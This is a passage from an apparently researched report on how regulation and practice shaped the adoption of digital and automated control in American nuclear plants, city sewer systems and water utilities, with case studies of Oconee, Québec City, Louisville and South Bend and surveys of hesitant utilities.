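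Dorman, the NRC's executive director, had proposed most of this in August 2022. He wrote that there was too little experience to estimate the probability of a shared digital fault reliably. For the most important systems, an applicant therefore has to assume a pessimistic probability and calculate how much the risk of core damage would rise. It cannot argue that careful programming has made such a fault a hundred times rarer. In the example above, the owner could not rely on the figure of one shared failure in 1,000 demands, and might have to show that the plant would be safe enough even at one in 100.

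The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, wanted similar flexibility for the independent manual controls. Dorman's staff advised against it because operators would need those controls if the digital system failed. The commissioners allowed it anyway, so an applicant may propose another approach if the plant's design is as safe.

The NRC had already made changes to less important equipment easier. Guidance issued in May 2018 clarified when owners could install digital replacements without first asking for its approval. Benner and Arndt report that companies found the guidance vital for replacing obsolete parts.

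### Countries that went digital earlier

By the time the NRC approved Oconee's digital protection system, plants in France, South Korea, Japan, Germany and several other countries were already running all-digital ones with their regulators' approval.

Some regulators accepted digital control only with a hardwired backup. Britain required one at Sizewell B, and Finland required an automatic one at Olkiluoto 3. In late 2009, the French, British and Finnish regulators jointly questioned whether Areva's Teleperm systems were independent of one another. France had adopted digital control well before the United States, but its regulator raised these doubts only weeks before the NRC approved the same platform.

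The age of American plants probably explains part of the gap. Their builders designed them around analogue equipment, so an owner who installs a digital system has to fit it into an old plant and change the safety case. A new reactor can have digital protection from the start. NRC staff have completed their review of South Korea's APR1400, a new reactor design, and Benner and Arndt count it among the agency's successes in licensing digital control.

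### Blocked technology or missing evidence?

*Safety-Related Instrumentation and Control Pilot Upgrade* (Hunton, England and colleagues, 2023) blames regulatory barriers for largely preventing plants from modernising their main protection systems. Several of its authors worked for Constellation, which was then seeking approval for the Limerick upgrade, but what happened at Oconee supports their account. Duke modernised the ordinary controls there as soon as they caused trouble, so a shortage of money or distrust of computers can't easily explain why it did not modernise the protection system until 13 years later.

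It is less clear that the delay kept out a safer technology. Dorman agrees that digital systems are more reliable and bring safety benefits, and they can check themselves for faults. But Hunton and colleagues write that the old protection systems "have performed their functions admirably", and complain instead about the rising cost of maintaining them. The faults that had shut Oconee down were in its ordinary controls, which Duke was free to replace.

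The applicants' own failings caused much of the review time. Duke first applied with an unfinished design, and Constellation's application had gaps. Suppliers can fix such problems by preparing better, but neither they nor the NRC could have calculated a trustworthy probability for a shared software fault. Requiring a diverse backup was a reasonable response, and British and Finnish regulators did much the same, but it meant that owners had to buy more equipment.

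Regulation better explains why so few owners applied. Hunton and colleagues found that even after the NRC had simplified its approval process, companies were reluctant to be the first to use it for a major protection system. The first applicant pays to find out what the regulator will accept, and later applicants can copy its documents. The Department of Energy's $50 million offset some of that cost at Limerick.

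### Remote and autonomous reactors in 2026

In April 2026 the NRC proposed rules called Part 57 for microreactors, which are much smaller than conventional power reactors. According to an NRC summary, applicants could include remote monitoring and remote or autonomous operation in their designs. POWER reports that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet. Many of these reactors would cool themselves by gravity and natural convection and need little or no action from an operator when something goes wrong. The NRC could then analyse the worst conceivable accident instead of a long list of possible ones, so approval would depend less on the control software. The NRC expects to issue permits and licences in 6 to 12 months.

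The NRC invited comments on Part 57 until 15 June and asked specific questions about remote and autonomous operation, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. Part 57 was still a proposal in late October, when gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* that a different rule was the first major reactor rule completed under the president's order to speed up licensing. That rule lets applicants reuse test data from government demonstration reactors.

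Software that learns its behaviour from data would be hard to approve as a protection system under the NRC's existing approach. The agency trusts software largely because it can see that people specified each function and then checked the program against the specification. A learned controller has no line-by-line specification for its decisions.

Researchers have begun with ordinary control instead. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced a test on PUR-1, a low-power reactor at Purdue University whose protection and control systems were already fully digital. The team first adjusted the reactor's power remotely with a conventional control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make the loop more autonomous. The reactor's own safety systems kept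 full control throughout.

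## Cities that put their sewers under real-time control, 1999 to 2021

The owner of an American nuclear plant needs approval for the protection software itself. City sewer regulators are more concerned with how much sewage reaches the river, so a city can often choose between building storage tanks and making better use of its existing pipes. Québec City, Louisville in Kentucky and South Bend in Indiana did some of both, and used computers to operate the sewer gates.

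### Why storage stands empty while sewage spills

A combined sewer carries sewage and rainwater in the same pipe. In dry weather everything flows to a treatment plant. Heavy rain can bring more water than the pipes and the plant can handle, and the excess runs untreated into a river or creek, which is called a combined sewer overflow. Cities allow it because the water would otherwise back up into streets and basements.

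Louisville's first sewers emptied straight into its creeks and the Ohio River. When the city opened a treatment plant in 1958, its engineers built diversions in the sewers that sent a limited flow to the plant and let the rest continue to the river. Tao, Pleau and colleagues (2020), in *Analytics and Optimization Reduce Sewage Overflows to Protect Community Waterways in Kentucky*, count 101 active outfalls, which used to release nearly seven billion US gallons (about 26 million cubic metres) in a typical year.

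Some of this sewage spilled while other parts of the system still had room. A thunderstorm can fill the sewers on one side of a city and leave those on the other side nearly empty. Water also takes hours to cross a large network, so peak flows from different districts arrive at different times. Operators could move some gates remotely or by hand, but they knew little about the water levels or the coming rain, and they tended to be cautious.

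Suppose a city has two storage pipes, one in the west and one in the east, that can each hold 10 million gallons. If the gates are fixed, each pipe takes only the water from its own side, but movable gates let the city share the water between the two pipes.

| Storm | Excess water in the west (million gallons) | Excess water in the east (million gallons) | Overflow with fixed gates (million gallons) | Overflow with perfect sharing (million gallons) |
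|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy in the west only | 14 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Moderate everywhere | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy everywhere | 14 | 14 | 8 | 8 |

Sharing helps only in the first storm. In the second nothing spills anyway, and in the third both pipes are full.

Real-time control (RTC) lets a city use this spare room by adjusting gates, valves and pumps in response to live measurements. Cities have tried it on real sewers since the 1960s, according to *Towards the long term implementation of real time control* (Van der Werf, Kapelan and Langeveld, 2022). In the 1970s American researchers studied whether central automation of combined sewers was technically and socially feasible. RTC spread slowly, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still found relatively few documented examples in large systems when it published a guide for engineers, *Real Time Control of Urban Drainage Networks*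 (2006).

### Québec tests the idea before building tanks

In the 1980s the lower St-Charles River, which runs through the middle of Québec City, had the worst faecal bacteria contamination in the province. After rain, the count could exceed 50,000 per 100 millilitres, when the limit for swimming was 200. The sewers overflowed more than once every five days in summer. The provincial authorities decided to allow at most two overflows into the St Lawrence and four into the St-Charles from 15 May to 15 September.

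*Giving the rivers back to the public* (Pleau, Fradet and colleagues, 2010), written by the city's consulting engineers, reports their estimates for meeting the limits. With fixed gates, the city would need 17 tanks and two tunnels, with a total volume of 232,000 cubic metres, at a cost of $250 million. With predictive control, it would need 14 tanks holding 132,000 cubic metres, and the whole plan would cost $130 million.

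Earlier estimates of the saving were smaller. Villeneuve, Jolicoeur and colleagues (2000), in *The Choice of a Real-Time Control Strategy for Combined Sewer Overflow Control*, simulated three control strategies over 32 real storms. Predictive control was the cheapest, costing 22 per cent less than a conventional plan. *Real–Time Control of Collection System to Reduce Cost of Combined Sewer Overflow*, published the same year, gives the same percentage and explains that the city could build four storage facilities instead of seven.

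The Quebec Urban Community first tried the controller on two existing tunnels in its western network. Together they could hold about 18,000 cubic metres. The pilot cost $3.2 million and was running by mid-August 1999, as Pleau, Pelletier and colleagues (2001) report in *Global predictive real-time control of Quebec Urban Community's westerly sewer network*. That was about $180 per cubic metre of storage, compared with about $1,100 in the next phase, which was mostly new tanks.

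The system used radar and rain gauges to forecast rainfall two hours ahead for each square kilometre. An optimiser then calculated a flow set point for each of five control sites. The set points appeared on the operator's screen, and the system sent them out only after the operator acknowledged them. Local controllers then moved the gates. This put the pilot somewhere between advisory mode and closed loop. The operator could also take over any gate.

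| Five main overflow sites | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Overflow with fixed gates (cubic metres) | 185,400 | 129,000 |
| Overflow with predictive control (cubic metres) | 47,300 | 22,000 |
| Reduction in volume | 75% | 83% |
| Reduction in number of overflows | 43% | 43% |

The figures for fixed gates are presumably model estimates, since the same storms could not fall on the city twice. The pilot's goals were to cut the volume by 50 per cent and the number of overflows by 60 per cent. It easily beat the first goal but missed the second, although Pleau and colleagues write that the results confirmed the system could achieve its objectives. Missing the second goal mattered because the province had limited the number of overflows, and the city still needed tanks to meet that limit.

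Van der Werf and colleagues give Québec's reduction in overflow as 87 per cent in their summary table and 83 per cent in their text, citing for both an earlier paper by the city's engineers, *Global optimal real-time control of the Quebec urban drainage system* (2005). The engineers' ten-year account supports the 83 per cent figure, but only for 2001 and only at the five sites, whereas the review applies it to the city's total overflow. The 87 per cent figure does not appear in that account. The reduction for the two years together was 78 per cent.

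It is harder to tell whether the computer did better than people would have. Lavallée, Bonin and colleagues (2000) raised the question in *Start-Up, Operation and Performance of an Optimized Real time Control System*, but the results for 2000 and 2001 compare the computer with fixed gates. An operator with the same movable gates, live measurements and rain forecasts would probably have outperformed fixed gates too.

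By 2005 the city had added seven tanks, and its engineers studied four storms. Three were of a size expected every two to six months, and during these nothing spilled into the St Lawrence at the controlled sites. The fourth, of a size expected once in five years, filled all the storage the engineers examined, and 134,000 cubic metres overflowed.

### Louisville makes a new plan every five minutes

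Louisville's sewer district had used an inflatable dam to hold back water in one large sewer since the 1990s. For wider control, it turned to the engineering company Tetra Tech and to Csoft, the software that Québec used. The district studied the idea in 2000 and 2001 and started the system in 2006 with five existing sites. One was a flood-relief sewer 24 feet wide and 27 feet high, where gates could hold back 14.6 million gallons.

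Csoft uses model predictive control, which refineries adopted in the 1970s. Every five minutes it collects water levels, flows, gate positions, measured rainfall and a radar forecast. A detailed model calculates how much water will arrive from the parts of the network that the gates do not affect. The optimiser then plans the flow through each gate and pump for the next six hours, the shortest period that allows good use of the sites furthest upstream. The control system sends the set points to local controllers. Unlike in Québec's pilot, no one has to acknowledge each plan.

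Flow through a gate does not rise in proportion to the water level, so Csoft approximates the curve with short straight lines. Yes-or-no variables record which line applies and whether each pump is on. The full problem has about 33,000 yes-or-no variables and 103,000 constraints, and the optimiser has 90 seconds to solve it. In a test on eight moments from a storm, a standard solver given the whole problem failed to finish within 20 minutes on seven of them. Tetra Tech's programmers cut the time by keeping many of the yes-or-no values from the previous plan, solving for the rest, and repeating this if the answer was not good enough. Each problem then took about two or three seconds, and the score was within 0.01 per cent of the longer calculation's.

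The score is a sum of penalties. The heaviest go to the goals that matter most:

1. Keep water below the level at which it floods streets and homes.
2. Reduce overflows, and protect the most sensitive waterways first.
3. Give as much of the water as possible full treatment.
4. Empty the sewers quickly after the storm.
5. Avoid unnecessary movement of gates and pumps.

Engineers set each penalty in dollars per unit of volume. In an invented example, the penalty per thousand gallons is $100 for water above the flood level, $10 for spills into Beargrass Creek, which runs past homes and parks, and $2 for spills into the much larger Ohio River. If a storm brings four million gallons more than the sewers can hold below the flood level, the penalty would be $400,000 for keeping that water in the pipes, $40,000 for spilling it into the creek, and $8,000 for spilling it into the river, so the controller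 sends it to the river. Nobody pays these sums, which only express priorities. With these penalties, the controller would allow one gallon of flooding to keep more than 50 gallons out of the river. Setting them is therefore a public policy decision as well as an engineering one.

The design allows for bad forecasts and broken equipment. Penalties count for less towards the end of the six hours, when the rain forecast is least reliable. Extra penalties apply once the water in a storage site comes within two feet of its maximum. If two sensors measuring the same level give readings that are too far apart, the software rejects both. If a gate sticks, the optimiser treats it as fixed and plans around it.

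If communications or a sensor fail, each site can run on its own local rules. The district also added backup power and emergency weirs, low walls that let water escape if it rises too far. *Potential and limitations of modern equipment for real time control* (Campisano, Cabot Ple and colleagues, 2013) gives the general principle that even the worst failure should leave a sewer no worse off than having no control. An inflatable dam, for example, should deflate when the power fails. A gate that failed shut could flood a district even in dry weather, though Van der Werf and colleagues knew of no reported case.

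### What Louisville's operators feared

At first, operators worried that artificial intelligence would replace some of them, but their main concern was that a malfunction would send sewage into streets and homes. Tao and colleagues describe winning the operators' confidence as a major challenge.

The district involved operators early. *An Operational Perspective to Real Time Control for Consent Decree Compliance* (Akridge, Bingham and colleagues, 2006) reports that operations staff joined what had been an all-engineer design team and did some of the local programming. The district also started each new site with a large operating margin. In a storage sewer, it first set the highest permitted water level well below the design value, then raised it as the controller proved reliable. This left some storage unused in the early storms, but a mistake would have done less harm.

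Operators could, and still can, take full control of any site at any time. They also saw the system cope with equipment faults during heavy rain, which eased the fear of flooding. Tao and colleagues say the district still needs its operators and that their work has become more technical, but do not compare staff numbers before and after.

The system kept back 620 million gallons in its first nine months and more than 600 million the next year. The second figure is about 9 per cent of the old typical-year overflow, slightly less than the 10 to 20 per cent that Akridge and colleagues gave for the first phase. Rainfall differs from year to year, so the gap may not mean much. By 2018 the district had nearly 30 controlled facilities. From simulations of a typical year of rain, it estimated that annual overflows had fallen by four billion gallons, and credited half of that to control and the rest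 to other work such as separating rainwater from sewage.

The district says it saved $200 million to $300 million on construction, or 20 to 30 per cent of the total cost, by cancelling some storage projects and shrinking others. EPA's collection of case studies, *Smart Data Infrastructure for Wet Weather Control and Decision Support* (2021), reports a saving of $117 million on a plan that would have cost $200 million. The remaining $83 million matches the programme cost that Akridge and colleagues reported in 2006, so EPA's figure probably describes the earlier plan. Both savings are relative to the cost of a plan that the city did not carry out.

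Five of the eight people who wrote the main account worked for Tetra Tech, including its president, and they prepared it for an award competition. EPA also thanks a Tetra Tech manager for contributing to its case studies. But the evidence for continued use is better than for most vendors' success stories. In *Louisville MSD's Data Driven Digital Transformation Journey Over 20 Years* (2023), district and Tetra Tech staff still reported the same savings 17 years after the start.

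### South Bend: sensors first, then valves

South Bend has a little over 100,000 people, but its sewers used to spill one to two billion gallons a year into the St Joseph River. They also overflowed 25 to 30 times a year in dry weather, when they should not overflow at all. In 2004 the city began a research project with the universities of Notre Dame and Purdue, which led to a company called EmNet. From 2008 EmNet's sensors sent flow and level readings from more than 120 places in the network.

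Only part of the system controlled the sewers automatically. The sensors, maps and alarms gave people information, and dry-weather overflows ended within a year, apparently mainly because crews now knew where to look. A computer model of the sewers also simulated the effects of different storms, and both the control system and the staff used the results.

The automatic part consisted of valves on nine lines that feed the main sewer along the river. Jay Landers, writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers, says the city began installing them in 2010. EPA dates the launch of the complete system to 2012. Small programs, rather than a central optimiser like Louisville's, control the valves by trading the main sewer's spare capacity among themselves, as in a commodities market. Operators can override the programs at any time.

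By 2014 the overflow volume had fallen by about 70 per cent, or a billion gallons a year, according to EPA. The city's original target had been 25 per cent.

### How a percentage can mislead

For the same city, van der Werf and colleagues report a predicted reduction of 25 per cent and a measured one of about 50 per cent. They conclude that the controller cannot account for all of the measured gain. Rainfall changed from year to year, the model was imperfect, and the city altered its sewers while the system was running. EPA's figure of 70 per cent has a similar problem. The sensors also helped South Bend maintain its pipes better, and from 2012 the city was separating sewers and improving its treatment plant.

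Measured gains can also look too large because the old system worked badly. Suppose a city spills 100 million gallons a year through poorly set gates, and resetting them once, without any computer, could cut this to 80 million. If a controller cuts it to 60 million, the gain is 40 per cent over the old system but only 25 per cent over well-set gates. Van der Werf and colleagues note that few researchers use the better baseline, in which each gate follows the best single fixed rule.

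Simulated gains have a different weakness, because every gate and sensor usually works in a simulation. The review therefore treats them as an upper limit on what the same controller can achieve in practice. Wilmington, Delaware, did not immediately get the performance it expected from its controller. EPA reports that sediment or roots had blocked up to half of some pipes, and that one pump station's controls did not work as documented.

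The estimated benefit also depends on which storms are simulated. In the two-pipe example, perfect sharing cuts the overflow from the three storms by a third, from 12 million gallons to 8 million, but the reduction would be 100 per cent if only the first storm were simulated and zero if only the last were. Among the 17 studies that van der Werf and colleagues compare, some cover ten years of rain or more and one covers a single storm.

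They recommend comparing each result with the best any controller could achieve in the same sewers. For the volume of overflow, engineers can estimate this maximum by treating all the storage as one large basin, as in the last column of the example. Only three of the 17 studies report such a maximum. In one of them, control reduced pollution by 3 per cent when the maximum was 3.2 per cent, so the controller did nearly as well as possible, but little reduction was possible in those sewers. In another, the controller cut overflow by 13 per cent when the maximum was 19.7 per cent. Without the maximum, the second controller looks far better than the first.

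The published percentages are a poor guide to how much another city would gain, though the gains in the three cities were real. Québec's pilot used tunnels that had been partly empty, and Louisville measured the water it held back and later treated.

### How a consent decree pushes a city towards control and locks it into concrete

A city has little financial reason to stop its sewer overflows if the sewage flows downstream to somebody else. In the United States, the federal government can change this with a consent decree, a court-enforced agreement in which a city promises to cut its pollution by set dates. Once a city must reduce its overflows, a cheap way to do so becomes valuable. In Louisville's early studies, real-time control cost between a tenth and a quarter as much as new storage for each gallon of overflow prevented. The city's decree required the first phase of control, and Akridge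 and colleagues write that the sewer district itself proposed further phases.

The regulatory push was weaker in South Bend. The city installed its first sensors independently of EPA's enforcement campaign, according to StateScoop's *South Bend, Indiana, finalizes 'smart sewer' plan after 5 years of retooling* (2021). EPA and the state had asked for a long-term plan in 2007, and the parties took nearly four years to agree on one. The resulting decree took effect in 2012 and required nine underground storage facilities, including a large tunnel, by 2031.

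The sensors were already working by then, but their data came too late to shape the decree. The city's director of public works, Eric Horvath, told Landers that engineers had sized many of the largest structures incorrectly, so the city would have built too much in some places and too little in others. The city would also have struggled to pay for the original plan. Nearly a third of households had incomes below $20,000 a year, and one household in five would have spent a tenth of its income on water and sewerage.

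The decree named the structures South Bend had to build, so the city could not build something else without changing the decree. In 2015 it hired a team to rework the plan with the new data, and it then negotiated for nearly five years with EPA, the Department of Justice and the state. In August 2021 they announced an amendment, which still needed public comment and a court's approval. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department, EPA and Indiana Amend Agreement* and Landers describe the main changes.

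| | 2012 decree | 2021 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost of remaining work | $700 million or more | $276 million |
| Deadline | 2031 | 2038 |
| Share of wet-weather flow captured and treated | 89% | 99.6% |
| *E. coli* bacteria in discharges, per 100 millilitres | 15,000 | Below 235 for nearly all discharges |

The Department of Justice says the city was able to develop the cheaper plan "in large part" because of its sensors. Engineers used years of measurements to compare millions of combinations of projects. Much of the saving therefore came from better planning, not only from moving valves during storms. The new plan also includes basins that disinfect water before releasing it, and gives the city seven more years to finish the work. Until then, the figures for capture and bacteria are forecasts.

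Negotiators had some reason to specify concrete tanks, because an inspector can check a tank's existence and capacity more easily than a promise to operate valves well. Québec's authorities avoided this problem by limiting the number of summer overflows, which left the city free to test real-time control before deciding how many tanks to build. North American grid operators had similar freedom under a balancing standard that measured results.

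A limit on the number of overflows can still favour one kind of controller over another. Van der Werf and colleagues cite control methods that reduce the total volume of overflow but cause more frequent overflows. A city under a limit like Québec's could not use such a method even if it put less sewage in the river.

A city can also come to depend on real-time control. A refinery that switches off its model predictive controller usually earns a little less until someone switches it back on. Québec, however, made its tanks 43 per cent smaller because it expected a computer to manage them. If its operators left the computer off through a wet summer, the city would probably exceed its overflow limit, and it could not quickly build more storage.

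## Why most water utilities held back

Nearly all North American water utilities use computers for simple control tasks, such as starting a pump when a tank is low. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations* (Rapp, Capener and Sowby, 2023) cites a figure of 93 per cent for the share that have a SCADA system, which gathers measurements in a control room and runs equipment by preprogrammed rules. Far fewer utilities have added an advanced control layer like the one that coordinates Louisville's sewer gates.

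### Doubts among Wisconsin's stormwater engineers

For *Barriers to Real-Time Control of Stormwater Systems* (2021), Naughton, Sharior and colleagues emailed a ten-question survey to 695 engineers in Wisconsin who deal with stormwater, the rain that runs off roofs and roads. Only 47 answered, and eight of them reported combined sewer overflows in their communities. Flooding and polluted runoff were much more common.

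| | Municipal engineers | Consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Asked | 125 | 570 |
| Answered | 18 (14%) | 29 (5%) |
| Average concern about cost (1 to 5) | 4.44 | 4.1 |
| Average concern about regulatory credit (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.18 |

Respondents worried most about the cost of real-time control (RTC), followed by operation and maintenance. Uncertain performance and regulatory obstacles came next, and legal issues and cybersecurity came last. Half the respondents weren't sure whether RTC was an effective way to manage stormwater. Nine of the 47, or 19 per cent, said their organisation was likely to consider it.

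If the 47 engineers who replied were a random sample, the true share among all 695 would probably lie between 8 and 30 per cent. But the engineers chose whether to reply, and those already interested in RTC may have been more likely to do so. Without any assumption about the 648 who did not reply, the share could be anywhere from 1 to 95 per cent.

The ranking of concerns below the top is also uncertain. The scale scored "don't know" as 3, between slight and moderate concern, and nearly 30 per cent of respondents were not at all familiar with RTC. An average of 3.18 may therefore reflect "don't know" answers as much as concern. That is a less likely explanation for the cost scores, which averaged above 4 in both groups.

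Municipal engineers seemed less willing than consultants to consider RTC (p = 0.046). However, Naughton and colleagues compared the two groups on at least 13 questions. With that many comparisons, at least one difference that large would appear about half the time even if the groups held identical views. The survey is decent evidence that engineers have these worries and that cost is prominent among them, but it can't show how many Wisconsin communities would refuse RTC.

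### Why a better pond may earn no credit

American cities with stormwater permits must limit the sediment their runoff carries into rivers. In Wisconsin, a city must show with a model that it removes 80 per cent of this sediment. Regulatory credit is the amount of removal the regulator lets the city count for each pond or filter.

Naughton and colleagues simulated a pond in Milwaukee that collects water from 0.2 square kilometres of mostly paved land. The existing outlet releases water whenever the depth exceeds 4.8 metres, the level of the permanent pool. In the model, they replaced it with a valve that stays shut until the water is 6 metres deep, then opens until the level falls back to 4.8. This keeps runoff in the pond longer, so more sediment sinks to the bottom. The researchers ran both versions through 30 years of recorded rainfall.

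| | Existing outlet | Controlled valve |
|---|---|---|
| Sediment removed each year | 70% | 96% |
| Peak flow expected once in five years (cubic metres per second) | 1.06 | 0.12 |
| Median peak flow (cubic metres per second) | 0.025 | 0.106 |

The share of sediment leaving the pond fell from 30 per cent to 4 per cent, but the city might not be able to count all of this improvement towards its removal standard. Suppose the standard is 80 per cent and the city has two districts, each producing 100 tonnes of sediment a year. It removes 70 tonnes in each, so it fails. A valve in one district raises the total removed from 140 to 166 tonnes, or 83 per cent. But if the regulator credits the pond with only what an ordinary pond removes, the city is still at 70 per cent on paper and has to remove another 20 tonnes elsewhere.

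Regulators usually set credits by type of device, drawing on research, experience and their own judgement. Some assume a removal rate for any device that captures a specified volume of water, such as 80 per cent in Maryland. Naughton and colleagues found little sign that governments had addressed real-time control directly in their stormwater rules, so a city might have no established figure to use for a controlled pond.

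Setting a sediment removal rate for controlled ponds is difficult because the same valve removes different amounts of sediment under different control rules. The regulator would need to specify the rule and know that the city was still following it years later, whereas an ordinary outlet has no program to change. Naughton and colleagues suggest giving controlled ponds a higher removal rate that depends on the site and the rule.

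A single rate would also leave out the valve's effect on flow during ordinary storms. The valve more than quadrupled the median peak flow, because it holds water back and then releases it quickly. That could erode a stream below the pond, although opening the valve only partway would reduce the problem. Some places, including Portland, Oregon, already limit flows to prevent erosion, so a city could improve its sediment control and still exceed its flow limit.

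The 96 per cent figure comes from the simulation, not from the team's measurements at the pond, although Marquette University Law School's *Interdisciplinary Research in Stormwater Management* (2021) describes the pond work as a field study. The valve always worked in the simulation, so a regulator has reason to allow for breakdowns, as with the simulated sewer controls that van der Werf and colleagues reviewed.

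### Liability for opening or closing a valve

Several of the same researchers had studied the legal risk in *Overcoming Legal and Institutional Barriers to the Implementation of Innovative Environmental Technologies* (Strifling, McDonald and colleagues, 2020), which examined dozens of real-time control projects and court decisions on cities' liability for stormwater. According to an excerpt in Marquette University Law School's *Real-time Control of Stormwater Management Systems* (2020), a city that actively chooses where the water goes becomes more exposed to claims of negligence or nuisance. Its sensors also collect so much data that it would struggle to deny knowing about a problem.

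Courts in several states protect cities from damage claims over decisions that involve weighing priorities, such as what to build. Albert Lea, Minnesota, followed an engineering study and spent its money on wastewater treatment and transport instead of enlarging its sewers to handle stormwater. A storm in 1997 left 18 inches of raw sewage in homeowners' basements, and the appeals court held that the city was immune, according to *Selected cases*, a collection of water-law summaries. Taft's *Lessons in Government Immunity for Sewer Districts* describes a similar result in Evansville, Indiana, where the city was carrying out a plan that set priorities for its drainage work.

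That protection is weaker when a rule imposes a duty that leaves officials nothing to decide. *Municipal Liability and Immunity for Stormwater Claims* (Bitar, 2023) lists such duties among the exceptions in Wisconsin, along with notice of a defect and the discharge of collected water. All three could matter for a pond with sensors and a valve. If the control program is set to open the valve at 6 metres and the valve stays shut, a homeowner's lawyer could argue that nobody had any discretion.

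Wisconsin's Supreme Court considered a related argument in a case about a municipality that had sent sewage around its treatment system and had a rule of thumb for when to do so. Boardman Clark's *Supreme Court Narrowly Affirms Discretionary Governmental Immunity* reports that the majority still found the decision discretionary, because state regulations required officials to consider the danger and the alternatives. Three justices dissented and wanted to narrow the immunity. The majority's reasoning may not apply to an automatic valve, which responds only to the factors its programmers included.

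A city can also face legal claims for leaving a pond alone. The Minnesota Court of Appeals (2024) revived landowners' claims that a city had in effect taken their property, in a dispute partly about its failure to manage pond levels. Strifling and colleagues' argument is plausible, but none of these cases depended on the use of an automatic controller. Rulings on dams, where people also store and release water on purpose, may be a better guide.

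The Wisconsin engineers ranked legal issues near the bottom of their list. This suggests that liability was not the main reason utilities held back, though city attorneys might have answered differently.

### Danish utilities prefer rules they can follow

Kirstein, Rungø and Löwe (2023), in *Reasons for urban water utilities' hesitance towards dynamic system operation*, interviewed operators and planners from six Danish utilities and held workshops with them. The utilities tended to build underground basins and tunnels rather than use real-time control. Staff had little experience of real-time control, didn't understand its algorithms and didn't know how much it would help the environment. They were also unsure how well a controller would perform after the sewers changed, for example through construction work. Departments didn't work together enough, some operators lacked motivation, and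 nobody had much time to address these problems.

*Automated screening of control potential with spatially explicit results to support dialogue* (Kirstein, Mikkelsen and colleagues, 2024), a fuller account of the project, explains why the benefits remained unknown. Utilities are usually advised to screen a network for suitability, then design and simulate a controller, and finally plan it in detail. They get no concrete estimate of the benefits until the second stage, which requires expertise and commitment. Few utilities start a separate planning process for something that may prove worthless.

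Over 14 months, the team developed a tool that uses the drainage simulations many utilities already run. For each storm, it calculates how much of the overflow would have fitted into empty storage and which gate would have sent it there. The utilities wanted to see this on a map for each overflow point, because a citywide percentage didn't help them compare the benefit of controlling a particular gate with the work and cost.

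Kirstein and colleagues report that academic researchers have concentrated on better algorithms instead of getting existing ones into use, and that the utilities preferred simple, understandable rules even if these prevented fewer overflows than a more advanced controller. This preference may be sensible. Suppose that an optimiser could prevent 100 overflows if it ran all the time, and a set of simple rules could prevent 70. If operators keep the rules on 95 per cent of the time and the optimiser on 60 per cent, and overflows are spread evenly, the rules prevent about 66 and the optimiser 60. Experience at refineries, where operators switched off controllers they could not follow, suggests that such a gap in uptime is possible.

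Simple rules can also work almost as well as any control could. Van Der Werf and colleagues compared sewer controllers with the best possible result for each sewer, and one that used local rules came closer to that limit than one that used MPC. The sewers and their goals differed, so this doesn't show that rules are better, but more complicated control clearly isn't always necessary.

The six utilities joined a long project about RTC, so they were probably more interested in it than most. Two of the three researchers behind the 2023 interviews worked for the engineering company Envidan, and the team was developing its own planning tool. That gave them some reason to stress the lack of information that the tool supplies. Still, the Wisconsin engineers reported similar uncertainty about whether RTC works.

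### Drinking water and the missing pump schedules

Drinking-water utilities could use advanced control to cut their electricity bills, because pumps use a lot of electricity and its price can vary during the day. Suppose that a 100-kilowatt pump has to run for 12 hours a day, and that electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour by day and 10 cents during a 12-hour night. A simple rule based on the tank's level might split the pumping equally between day and night, at a cost of $180 a day. Pumping only at night would cost $120. But some of that saving would come from keeping less water in reserve for a broken main or a failed pump, because the tank would have to hold enough for the whole day and would be at its lowest by evening.

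The calculation is harder when several pumps and tanks serve areas at different pressures, but these systems also stand to gain the most from optimisation. Researchers have worked on the problem since the 1980s. In *Is Real-Time Control Real?*, Walski, a water engineer at Bentley, which sells water-modelling software, mentions a 2019 review he co-wrote that cites about 100 papers on controlling water networks. Yet he had heard of only a handful of real applications to pumps, and some of those had failed in practice despite sound theory. He asked readers to send him examples, successful or not, and to say whether the software switched the pumps itself or only advised an operator. Some utilities may not publish what they do, but someone in his position should have heard of more applications if they were common.

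According to Abdul Gaffoor's University of Waterloo thesis, operators without advanced automated control usually run water networks conservatively and react to changes as they appear, which wastes energy and water.

Before ChatGPT came out, Rapp and colleagues surveyed large American utilities about their use of artificial intelligence, including machine learning, in drinking-water operations. They found contacts at 366 of the 493 utilities on a federal list of those serving at least 100,000 people, and received 49 valid responses. Twelve utilities, or 24 per cent, had experimented with AI, run AI analyses by hand or connected AI to part of their system. None had a fully integrated application in continuous use. Twenty-five of the other 37 said they planned to use AI within five years or might do so.

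Saving money was among the most common motives for using AI, but only two of the 12 users reported that it had saved them money. The most common obstacles were a shortage of expertise and doubt about whether the investment would pay off, followed by poor or insufficient data. One respondent wrote that software and programmers cost more than trained water professionals. Another worried that AI would keep people from learning how to do their jobs in an emergency, an argument Bainbridge had made 40 years earlier. Others saw nothing AI could do that their SCADA system wasn't already doing.

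Rapp and colleagues invited every utility for which they had a contact, and the 49 chose to answer, although the paper calls them a simple random sample. Some people replied that they did not know how to fill in the survey, so utilities unfamiliar with AI are probably underrepresented. Other utilities may have AI inside purchased equipment without realising it. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than 24 per cent, but fully automatic AI control is probably not common among large utilities, since none of the 49 had it.

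By 2026 utilities were using AI much more widely, though often for office work. In September, AWWA's *An AI series* (2026) reported that nearly 70 per cent of employees at DC Water, Washington's water utility, used AI tools for repetitive administrative tasks and similar work. At a conference in New Orleans that autumn, Charlotte Water's director, Angela Charles, described employees' worries about AI (Westerling, *WEFTEC 2026*, 2026). The utility responded by having employees help write a framework for using it. Water Online's *A Water Utility's AI Stop Command Must Reach Every Pending Task*, a guest column published in November, argues that the framework should next be tested in operations.

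*Water utilities aren't just adopting AI. They're setting the standard* (Alexander and Edwards, 2026) counts 107 AI initiatives in five regions. Alexander works for Xylem, which sells technology to water utilities. The count does not show what share of utilities have an initiative, or how many of the systems control equipment in closed loop.

### Savings, blame and budgets

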